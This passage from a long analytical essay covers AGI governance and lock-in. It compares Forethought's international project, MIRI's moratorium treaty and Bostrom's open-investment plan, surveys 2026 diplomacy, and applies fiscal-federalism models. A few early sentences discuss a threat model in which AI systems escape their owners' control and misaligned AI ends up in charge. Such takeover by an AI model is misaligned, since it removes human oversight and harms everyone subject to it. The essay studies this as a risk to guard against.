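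The reply is that a dominant institution would face an easier problem than today's companies. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability, spend years testing each system, and forbid everyone else to use anything more capable. But it could move this slowly only if it were already dominant. MacAskill expects dominance to come from winning a very fast race to improve AI, and a country in such a race would have little time for testing. The winner might take over the world with systems it did not fully control.

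If those systems then turned against their owners, the result could still be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think that a failure to control AGI would more likely leave misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people intended) in charge than return the world to ordinary politics. This leaves out the milder possibility that AI might, like civil servants, be useful and mostly obedient but unreliable in unusual situations. Institutions that relied on it would then still make mistakes and collapse.

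A majority vote among many copies of one AI would correct random errors but not the blind spots they all share, so the copies could fail together, as banks with identical portfolios do. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need, because a single hack might do worldwide damage to a highly centralised system. A regime could reduce this danger by using several different designs, but it would then have to keep all of them loyal.

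### Would rivals disappear?

Another note from the research group Forethought, *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project would decide which goals to give its AI. If the AI then improved itself rapidly into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then decide whether other people ever regained any power.

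The note treats this as one possibility among several. Progress might meet bottlenecks, or competitors might soon catch up. A private company is less likely than a state to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and step in. Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply chip-making equipment, unless the leading country shared its AI. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement continues, and whether a project can keep improving its AI without outside help, none of which is known yet.

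If rivals did survive, they would protect the world from a single tyranny, but each could still make its own system permanent at home. MacAskill also raises the possibility that future technology will strongly favour defence over attack. Conquest would then no longer remove bad governments, and whoever held territory or resources when this happened might keep them indefinitely.

Rivals might also use AI to bind one another. Two countries could build their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, and inspect each other's systems to confirm that they do. This would stop a member from withdrawing, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it would also remove the option of withdrawal that Bolivia used to get its exception for coca. A badly drafted rule could then last as long as the AI systems enforcing it. Countries could avoid this by setting an end date, and MacAskill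 notes that such treaties need not be indefinite.

### Would rulers want permanence?

MacAskill thinks that some people in power would try to make their control last. Leaders can better protect whatever they value by staying in power, since a successor might destroy it. One of his many historical examples is Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade began in 1209 and killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Technology that greatly extended life would also give rulers a selfish motive, since they could enjoy their power for longer.

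But a ruler who wants to stay in power doesn't necessarily want to make every policy permanent. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they themselves could not later change. Such a ruler would entrench his own position but stay free to change his mind. The regime could then last for a very long time while its policies changed, for better or worse.

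Longer lives alone might do little to entrench a regime. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. If he is right, loyal AI enforcement matters far more to the argument than solving the succession problem, which Bryan Caplan considered very important in the Soviet Union and China.

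Supporters of the idea have acknowledged its weaknesses. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. MacAskill's view is more moderate than his examples might suggest. He expects the variance in how good the long-term future could be to shrink by about a third this century, which would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

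### Three plans for AGI

People who consider permanent lock-in a serious possibility disagree about who, if anyone, should build AGI. One plan would have a group of governments build it together, another would have all governments prevent anyone from building it for now, and a third would leave it to companies that anyone in the world could invest in.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the first plan in detail. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members could not train a model using more than 10^27 basic arithmetic operations unless the project approved. Other countries that accepted the limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some of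 the AI, while those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder, because the author assumes the United States would not accept China in that role.

The project follows Intelsat's interim arrangements closely. Votes depend on investment, and the United States gets 52 per cent of them, so it can settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI and when to release it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States can block any of these decisions but needs at least five other founders to pass one.

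Companies could buy some of the 23 per cent of shares that are open to new investors, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent, the United States would own 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or 67.5 per cent of the voting shares. Unless the treaty counted votes in some other way, the United States would then have the two thirds needed for major decisions. Only the separate requirement for the founders' agreement would stop it from making those decisions alone, and the draft treaty in the note's appendix leaves that requirement out.

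Physical safeguards would support the voting rules. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leader of each founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. The switches would also create a risk of mistaken shutdown. If each of the nine leaders could shut the data centres down alone, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be 37 per cent.

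The author considers the note's specific proposals almost certainly wrong in places and supports an international project only tentatively. The author's main hesitations are that such a regime would be very unusual, might be bureaucratic and make poor decisions, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. The author doesn't currently plan to continue this line of research.

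Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published the second plan in November 2025. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which is one-thousandth of Forethought's limit and well below what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Governments would register and monitor any group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make compliance harder to verify.

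Nick Bostrom proposed the third plan in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. Each company's home country would regulate it, and stronger corporate governance rules would protect its shareholders. Bostrom argued that the plan could work soon because it relies on familiar laws and doesn't require the leading countries to give up much. Its most obvious drawback is that rich people and countries can buy more shares.

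| | Forethought's project | MIRI's treaty | Bostrom's open investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds AGI | Companies working for one joint project | Nobody, until it is safe | Private companies |
| What it centralises | The most advanced training and control of the resulting AI | Limits on chips, training and research | Little beyond what the host country already regulates |
| Who has most influence | The United States | The United States and China | The host country and large shareholders |
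| How it ends | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 | No end date | No end date, but owners can sell their shares |

### What happens when the deadline comes

Forethought's deadline is meant to stop the founders' first choices from becoming permanent. A companion note argues that designing a good government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AI's help. Intelsat's members replaced their interim terms, but the United States still needed its partners at the time. Once AGI could design chips and do scientific research, the United States might not need partners for much. Members would then be renegotiating the terms when the United States had the least reason to make concessions.

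The United States could also block any new terms it disliked, since amending the treaty requires two thirds of the votes. The draft doesn't specify what would happen if the members missed the deadline. If the interim terms continued, the five years after AGI could become the short period of entrenchment that leads to a permanent one.

The other founders would do better to settle the consequences of failure before AGI exists, when they will have the most bargaining power. The treaty could cut the American share of the vote automatically at the deadline, for instance to the 40 per cent that Intelsat's permanent terms allowed. It could also let the AI keep running only if six founders renew their permission. Neither rule would restrain a government that had already learned to run the AI without its partners' consent, so the physical safeguards would have to last at least as long as the legal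 ones.

MIRI's treaty has no deadline, but it would not create an AGI to enforce it. Human governments would run it, and they could still quarrel, neglect their duties or change their minds. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI, so the right to leave would be nearly worthless on the one subject the treaty covers. The monitoring might also have to grow, because better methods let people train the same AI with fewer chips. If a home computer were eventually enough, the treaty would need something close to the surveillance that Bostrom considered for home-made pathogens.

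Bostrom's plan adds the least new authority, so there is less for anyone to seize at the start. But shareholders' rights depend on courts and police, and a company with superintelligence might be able to ignore both. Forethought warns that a chief executive could outwit the board or stop obeying it. The host government might prevent this by taking over the company, but foreign shareholders would then have only that government's promise to respect their property.

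### Monopoly or race

The main argument against a single project is that it creates the central power a tyrant would need. Competing companies and countries can expose one another's mistakes, and an engineer or customer who objects to one of them can go to another. Under a monopoly, a single group chooses the AI's goals, and anyone who takes over that group controls the technology. If, as Robin Hanson believes, organizations decay without competitors, a single project could also become slow and badly run, and mishandle the technology even if everyone involved meant well.

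The case for a joint project begins with the claim that a race may also end with one winner. If a small lead in AI turns into an overwhelming one, competition will not keep power divided for long, and the winner might be a single government or company with no partners to restrain it. Competitors would also have less time to test their AI and stronger reasons to build weapons with it. A joint project with no close rival could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment, and each member would have a reason to insist on checks against the others.

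Forethought uses similar reasoning to argue for a project run by a coalition of democracies rather than by every country. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people increases the number represented a hundred-million-fold, while expanding the coalition to represent all eight billion increases it only about eightyfold. But people left out of the coalition would have little protection if its members agreed to exploit them. Forethought therefore wants the project to offer outsiders major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

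Whether a race or a joint monopoly is more likely to lead to permanent tyranny depends mostly on how suddenly AI improves. Suppose, using invented figures, that a race would lead to it 30 per cent of the time if progress were sudden and 2 per cent if it were gradual, while a joint monopoly would do so 10 per cent of the time in either case. The monopoly would then be safer only if the chance of sudden progress were above about 29 per cent. Two people who fear tyranny equally can therefore support opposite policies because they disagree about how likely sudden progress is.

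### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The heads of leading AI companies have asked for more coordination. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, wrote in December that governments had largely ignored such appeals.

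The United States opposes any global authority over AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House official saying that Washington would press the G20, a group of major economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Anews, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called AI almost completely good, but said that people had to manage its bad elements very carefully.

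His government is more willing to work with chosen partners. On 15 November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Five of the ten signatories, including the United States, are also on Forethought's list of founding members. The declaration doesn't commit the signatories to build AI together, but it suggests that Washington finds it easier to cooperate with a few countries that make or buy important technology than to accept rules for everyone.

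The United States and China have begun to discuss the risks. At the White House in September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two countries to compare their methods for testing advanced models. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that in his remarks on 10 November he did not say whether the alert system was working yet.

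The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, and they have yet to decide which military actions the understanding covers. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, which said Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

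Britain hopes to go further when it leads the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament on 30 November that he would seek a "Manchester" pact to keep AI under human control. Developers would have to report dangers and incidents, and independent experts could test their models, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The pact would not stop AI development, and so far it is only a British proposal. It would need American and Chinese approval, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. Without those two countries, the pact would leave out the leaders in AI development.

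None of these arrangements gives an international body power over AI, so none could plausibly become a permanent world authority in its present form. But governments could change their minds quickly after a disaster or a sudden advance, and Forethought wrote its plan partly so that a carefully considered design would be ready if they did. An authority designed in a few weeks would be less likely to have a deadline that binds its strongest member or voting rules without loopholes.

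Trager also sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China for now. He proposes a new international organization to set standards for AI, modelled partly on the bodies that govern global finance. The Basel accords on bank capital spread widely without legal force, so such an organization might achieve a good deal before the great powers trust each other enough to sign a treaty. Countries could leave it easily. But if most of them adopted its safety tests and the tests missed a danger, they would all be exposed at once. Bank regulators had the chance to correct their mistake after 2008, but with advanced AI, countries might not.

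## Can too little coordination also fix the future badly?

Some writers think that competition with nobody in charge could settle the future as firmly as a world government could. An international body that any country can leave has little power to make a mistake permanent, but its members would go on competing. The groups that win come to control more land, money and people, and their way of life spreads whether or not most people would have wanted it.

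### Winning and living well

Rivalry encourages progress when what helps a competitor win also makes people's lives better. In his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described what happens when it doesn't. In one of his examples, a few rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their free time making art. They multiply until food runs short. Rats that give up art to search for food then raise more young, and after enough generations no rat makes art, even if all the rats would have preferred to have small families and keep making art.

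The advantage needn't be large. Suppose 1 per cent of the rats give up art, which lets them raise 2 per cent more surviving young than the others in each generation. They will make up half the population after about 232 generations and 99 per cent after about 464. Reaching half would take about 5,800 years with human generations of 25 years, but under eight months for software that copied itself once a day.

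Alexander named four things that hold this process back today. People have resources to spare, so they can do things that don't help them compete. Physical limits stop anyone from going too far, since even the harshest employer has to let workers sleep. Companies have to please customers to win, and politicians have to please voters. People also coordinate through laws, customs and agreements. He expected technology to weaken the first three, so people would have to rely more on coordination. For example, companies whose machines did everything would no longer need to offer conditions that human workers would accept.

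Bostrom had made a similar argument in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined minds running on computers that delegated more and more of their thinking to specialized programs. If conscious experience used resources without improving their work, minds without it would outcompete the rest. Art, humour and play might disappear too. Bostrom suggested that people use them partly to show off their abilities, which future minds might prove more efficiently by opening themselves to inspection. He concluded that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such an outcome, by changing which ways of life do best. A world authority might, for instance, tax nonconscious minds and subsidize conscious ones.

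These scenarios are very speculative. Nobody knows whether a mind could do difficult work without being conscious, and if every capable mind is conscious, competition will not remove consciousness. There is better support for the general claim that competition can lead to outcomes people would not have chosen, because this seems to have happened before.

### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi's main historical example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the spread of farming. Farming feeds more people on the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have rejected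 the change if given a choice. Assadi points out that nobody decided on farming, so it wasn't really a mistake, though the geographer Jared Diamond called it the worst in human history.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise between powerful states that leaves each somewhat dissatisfied doesn't count. Neither does competition that people set up on purpose, such as a market or an election. An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad. Farming, for example, eventually made modern medicine and cities possible, and few people alive today would undo it.

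Farming did not fix the world forever either, since the Industrial Revolution transformed farming societies. Assadi describes two ways the results of competition might last much longer. If invention eventually stops, no new technology will change which practices win, and the winning ones could stay in place indefinitely. Competition could also change what the competitors want, so that even if they later gained the power to choose their future together, they would choose it with altered values.

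The modern world seems to be evidence against this. Countries keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage. In Assadi's example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He replies that competition may be unusually weak now, because most people live far above subsistence and can tolerate some waste, and because technology changes too quickly for competition to sort good institutions from bad ones before conditions change again. If growth and invention slowed, both protections would weaken. His reply is reasonable, but it rests on a prediction about the distant future that nobody can test.

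Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

| Condition | How it would help | Example | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world government | It could ban practices that win but that people don't want | None so far | It could break up or become a tyranny |
| Strong coordination between independent states | They could agree to give up such practices together | The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals | States find it hard to commit themselves to a bargain |
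| A strong advantage for defence | Groups could ignore their competitors without losing their territory | Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands, before farmers had ships that could reach them | Future weapons may favour attack |

People can sometimes coordinate without any government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, enforced their own system for sharing their waters. They limited the number of licences and divided the waters into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places.

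States have a harder problem, because a bargain can change how strong they are. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some disputed resources. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 per cent of the resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more later. To prevent this, countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke the agreement, or jointly build machines to enforce it. Assadi is cautious about the machines. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write inspection software that looked honest but let one side cheat on an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winning program could pass off an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, letting a country get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

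If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who thought each of these as likely as not would have to put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more. To get that minimum below 1 per cent, they would need to be about 79 per cent confident at every step that the condition would hold. Assadi wants to show how much a person has to believe to dismiss the possibility, and he offers no estimates of his own. His calculation also assumes that humanity survives and that uncontrolled AI does not take over. A 20 per cent chance that one of these disasters comes first would lower the minimum from 12.5 to 10 per cent.

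The weak point is the assumption that, with no world government, no strong coordination and no advantage for defence, competition is certain to produce a future people would not have chosen. It might still produce roughly what they would have chosen, as it often does when companies have to please their customers. If that happened half the time, the minimum probability would also fall by half, to 5 or 6 per cent, which is still high for an outcome that could last indefinitely.

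Assadi does not recommend a world government. He cites Caplan's warning about a totalitarian one and thinks coordination between independent states may be more promising. He also doubts that people can do much about the problem, because if competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competing may not achieve much either. Alexander noticed that the officials of any coordinating institution also compete with one another, for jobs and status. A world government would make it possible to choose the future, but rivalry among its factions might still decide what it did.

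### Is the system of states already locked in?

Some advocates of world government say it is too late to worry about lock-in, because the world is already locked into something like Ord's undesired dystopia, in which no country dares to be the first to leave an arms race. Governments and ideologies change, but no great power will hand its forces to a common authority, so states keep developing dangerous weapons and now race to build advanced AI.

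The system is certainly entrenched, but its age is weak evidence that it is locked in, because a system that was only fairly durable could have lasted as long. Historians often date it to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, although many dispute this. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year, it would still have had about a two-in-three chance of lasting the nearly 400 years since then. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 years would be less than 1 in 20,000.

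A lock-in needs something that would keep change unlikely even if circumstances changed a great deal. States have usually stopped would-be conquerors by joining together against them, which works only while no country is stronger than all the others combined. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15 per cent today to 95 per cent. If that country outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, its share would be about 76 per cent, which would still make its economy three times the size of all the others together. It might then be able to end the system of independent states by conquest.

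States have also changed how they treat one another. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and neither now prepares to fight the other. Relations between states have therefore varied widely without a world government. Independent states can still unite, whereas a world tyranny would have no outsiders to break it up. The system of states is better seen as a trap that its members might escape, although they could lose the chance if competition changed what they wanted or if invention stopped.

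### Putting off the irreversible choices

A tyrant or an uncontrolled race could close off possibilities before anyone had worked out which were worth having. Ord and MacAskill have therefore proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction and permanent collapse to a very low level, which Ord calls existential security. A "long reflection" would follow, in which people postponed irreversible choices while they tried to work out what is ultimately of value. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, which gives an attempt to spread to the stars as an example of a choice worth postponing.

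Waiting is attractive because it would lose far less than a bad choice could. If civilization could last a billion years, a thousand-year delay would use up a millionth of that time, while a bad choice could spoil nearly all of it.

The reflection would be difficult to arrange because everyone has to wait. If even one country sends settlers to other stars, their descendants may spread beyond anyone's reach, and the choice is no longer open. Every country with the technology would have a reason to go early, since latecomers might find the best places taken. The groups least interested in reflection would be the most eager to leave, and a group that cared only about expanding would accept no bargain that limited it. Making everyone wait would therefore require a power that could detect preparations anywhere and stop them, by force if necessary. That power would also be well placed to decide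 which acts counted as irreversible and when the reflection was over. It would be close to Bostrom's singleton, and humanity would have to create it before working out what it should do.

The power would also have to last. Ord suggested a period of reflection lasting centuries or more, the Global Priorities Institute perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million years. The table shows how reliable the restraint would have to be for a 90 per cent chance of holding the whole time.

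| Suggested by | Length assumed | Highest acceptable chance of failure each year |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 300 years | 1 in 2,800 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 30,000 years | 1 in 285,000 |
| MacAskill | 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million |

Writing is about 5,000 years old, so no recorded institution has lasted nearly as long as either of the two longer periods. Any institution that met these standards would be among the most entrenched in history.

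Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, rejected the proposal largely because it would need a strong world authority to suppress change for a very long time. His view that organizations decay without competitors strengthens the objection, since the reflection would take place under a slowly worsening government. People also learn what they value partly by trying different ways of living, so an authority that prevented too much change would leave them with less to reflect on.

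Supporters can reply that the restraint need only cover a few irreversible acts, leaving people free to change everything else. States have managed something like this without a world government. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 put rival territorial claims on hold, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other bodies in space. Both have held so far, but no country has yet been in a position to make a large profit by breaking either one.

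Norms can also restrain people, but perhaps not well enough. Scientists widely agreed that nobody should yet create babies with edited genes, and many countries banned it. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had created some anyway. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and few if any others have followed him, so the norm recovered. That recovery would have come too late if his experiment had been irreversible for everyone.

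Another possibility is mutual deterrence, in which several powers could each threaten to punish whoever acted first. This would avoid giving one authority control. But the reflection is supposed to begin only after humanity is safe, and humanity might not be safe while armed rivals watch one another for centuries. If they had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of fighting a catastrophic war, the chance of at least one in 300 years would be about 26 per cent.

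A short list of forbidden acts would also miss gradual changes. No single step in the spread of farming was irreversible, so a rule against irreversible acts would not have stopped it. Similarly, a period of reflection that allowed most competition could end with people whose values competition had already changed. The narrow version of the proposal therefore answers much of Hanson's objection but gives up some of the protection needed if Assadi is right.

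More time might not produce better answers either. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that the long reflection treats a lack of time to think as humanity's main problem, when the deeper problem is people's flaws. If so, people would need ways to find and correct their errors while they reflected, and an authority that feared change might prevent corrections as well as mistakes.

Wanting to keep the future open is a good reason to avoid a permanent world authority, but it isn't by itself a reason to coordinate less, though people often treat it as one. When countries reject a common rule, they leave one another free to do things that nobody can undo. A race to settle other stars, for example, could make a ban on settlement permanently impossible, whereas a ban would prevent settlement only while it lasted. Whether keeping options open favours more or less coordination depends on which options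 each would close and how hard it would be to get them back.

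## How can the point where coordination turns harmful be located?

Economists have studied a milder version of this problem for decades, asking which decisions a central government should make and which it should leave to towns, provinces or member countries. Their models compare the gains and losses from a common policy, and some give an exact point at which the losses exceed the gains. But economists built these models for matters such as public spending and tariffs, where a mistake costs money and a later government can correct it, while some mistakes with catastrophic risks are permanent.

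### Spillovers against differences

The starting point is the decentralisation theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates published in 1972. Suppose that a public service benefits only the district that provides it, and that a local government can provide it as cheaply as the central government. Letting each district choose its own level of service is then at least as good as having the centre set one level for all, because a district that prefers the centre's level can still choose it. Local choice is better if the districts want different levels.

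The theorem assumes that the centre would treat every district alike. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gave two reasons to expect uniform treatment. A central government rarely knows what people in each place want, and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give some places more than others. His guideline was to give each task to the lowest level of government whose territory includes everyone who benefits from it or pays for it. By this guideline, a town can look after its street lights, but no government's territory includes everyone a pandemic could kill.

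Besley and Coate, in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, objected that a well-meaning central authority that could vary policy by place would avoid these disadvantages. They concluded that the case for local control must rest on how politics works. This fits the main fears about a world authority, which are about who would run it and what they would know.

Spillovers, the effects of one place's policy on people elsewhere, strengthen the case for central decision-making. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, modelled two regions that value a public good differently. The regions could be countries paying for disease control, where each country's spending also protects the other, but only a fraction α as much. A country that decides alone ignores the benefit to its neighbour and spends too little. A common authority counts both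 benefits but sets the same spending level for both countries.

In one version of the model, people's well-being is their private consumption plus θ ln *G*, where *G* is the protection they receive and θ is how much they value it. The common policy is better when

ln(1 + α) − α/(1 + α)

exceeds a number that depends only on how far apart the two values of θ are. Solving for α gives the tipping point.

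| How much more one country values protection | Spillover above which a common policy is better |
|---|---|
| 20% more | 10% |
| 50% more | 23% |
| Twice as much | 43% |

As the spillover approaches 100 per cent, the common policy is better however much the countries differ, because both get nearly the same protection whoever pays for it. Koethenbuerger found that stronger spillovers can at first increase the advantage of deciding separately, but only while separate decisions are already better, so the basic rule still holds.

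Competition between governments could be another spillover, if each lowers its standards to attract business. Oates thought the evidence for this was weak. In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states. None of the studies he reviewed found that the states then spent less on reducing pollution or that the environment got worse. But federal pollution laws stayed in force, so the states were competing above a common minimum, which countries often lack.

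### Why a union might take on too much

Countries, unlike most districts, can decide whether to join a common authority at all. Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2005), in *International Unions*, modelled this choice for countries of equal size that differ only in how much they want a public good. The well-being of country *i* is

*U*ᵢ = *y* − *g*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*H*(*g*ᵢ + β × the other members' total spending).

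Here *y* is income, *g*ᵢ is what the country spends on the good, and *a*ᵢ is how much the country values the good. *H* increases with spending, but at a decreasing rate, and β is the fraction of other members' spending that benefits the country. In the basic model, all members must spend the same amount, which they set by majority vote, so the country with the median preference determines the amount.

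A country joins if it gains more from the others' spending than it loses by accepting their policy. Members therefore have similar preferences, and they admit a newcomer only if it would not move the middle preference far. Stronger spillovers make the union larger or leave its size unchanged.

The model also gives a reason why a union might centralise too much. If the union can take over several policies, the middle country wants it to take over all of them, because each would be set at the level that country prefers. Countries further from the middle foresee this and stay out. If members instead commit beforehand to centralising only the few policies with the strongest spillovers, the union is at least as large and most of its members prefer this arrangement. A limited mandate can therefore encourage states to join as well as protect them.

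The model assumes that only members benefit from one another's efforts, though Alesina and colleagues say that relaxing this assumption would not essentially change the results. Asteroid defence is an extreme exception to this assumption, because a country that refused to help pay for it would be just as safe as the countries that paid. Limiting coordination to a short list of subjects would probably not be enough to persuade such a country to join.

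Alesina and colleagues also considered a union that sets a minimum and lets members do more. The following example applies their formulas to three countries, with β = 0.2 and a logarithmic *H*.

| | Least keen | Middle | Keenest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much it values the good | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Spending under a uniform rule | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spending under a minimum | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Change in well-being | +0.49 | +0.27 | −0.06 |

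The middle country votes for a low minimum because it knows that the country that cares most about the problem will add to it. Total well-being rises, but the country that cares most ends up slightly worse off. This arrangement could suit greenhouse gases, since extra cuts in one country make up for smaller cuts in another, but it would not suit a weakest-link problem, in which extra precautions in one country can't make up for a careless laboratory elsewhere.

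The keen country could instead help pay for the others' efforts. In the model, the ideal subsidy equals the benefit each unit of spending brings to the other members. With three countries and β at 0.2, that is 40 cents for every dollar a country spends. Members would vote for exactly this subsidy only if the middle country's spending matched the average.

### How many states should have to agree?

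In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock approached the problem through voting rules. They divided the costs of acting as a group into external costs, which are what a person expects to lose through other people's decisions, and decision-making costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement.

According to the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, external costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must, because each person can then block anything harmful. Decision-making costs rise, steeply so near unanimity, when each member can demand a large reward for its consent. The best rule has the lowest sum of the two costs. The table gives invented costs for a group of ten states.

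| States that must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if decisions cost three times as much | Total if external costs are ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 91 | 93 | 901 |
| 4 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 60 | 455 |
| 6 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 55 | 260 |
| 8 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 120 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

Eight of the ten states should ordinarily have to agree, six if delay would be very damaging, and all ten if a bad decision could greatly harm those who opposed it. Buchanan and Tullock likewise concluded that no single voting rule suits every subject, and that people would want near-unanimity before a government could alter their basic rights. An international body might therefore need only a modest majority to declare a health emergency but nearly every member's consent to begin monitoring private homes.

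*The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, observes that dictatorship would be the best rule if only decision-making costs mattered. It also says that a group should keep growing as long as leaving out the next community does more harm than the extra trouble of deciding with it. Members of more varied groups find agreement harder and have more to fear from one another's decisions, so they should do fewer things collectively. By that reasoning, a world authority should have fewer tasks than any national government.

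The same chapter treats the freedom to leave as a limit on harm. People can't lose much more from a bad local policy than it would cost them to move away. A family that could move for $20,000, for example, would lose roughly that much at most. This limit disappears once every country has the same policy, because people can no longer escape it by moving.

Requiring unanimity for a treaty protects governments from being harmed by decisions they didn't agree to, but it doesn't protect dissidents or people not yet born. If eight out of ten states must agree, any three can end a treaty that is up for renewal or keep one that the others want to repeal.

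### Rodrik's stricter test

Almost every policy affects other countries, so these spillovers alone can't show which subjects need global rules. Speed limits and petrol taxes affect the world price of oil, and education affects what a country exports, but few people want an international authority over any of these. Rodrik (2021), in *The Right Scope of Global Governance and Democracy Enhancement*, therefore proposes reserving binding global rules for two situations.

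Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, identifies two cases for international coordination. One is a global public good, which countries neglect because most of the benefit goes to others. The other is a "beggar-thy-neighbour" policy, which benefits a country only by harming others and leaves the world as a whole worse off. He gives the example of a country that controls the supply of a rare metal and restricts exports to raise the price. Pure tax havens are another example. The countries responsible may refuse to join an agreement against such policies because they would lose by it.

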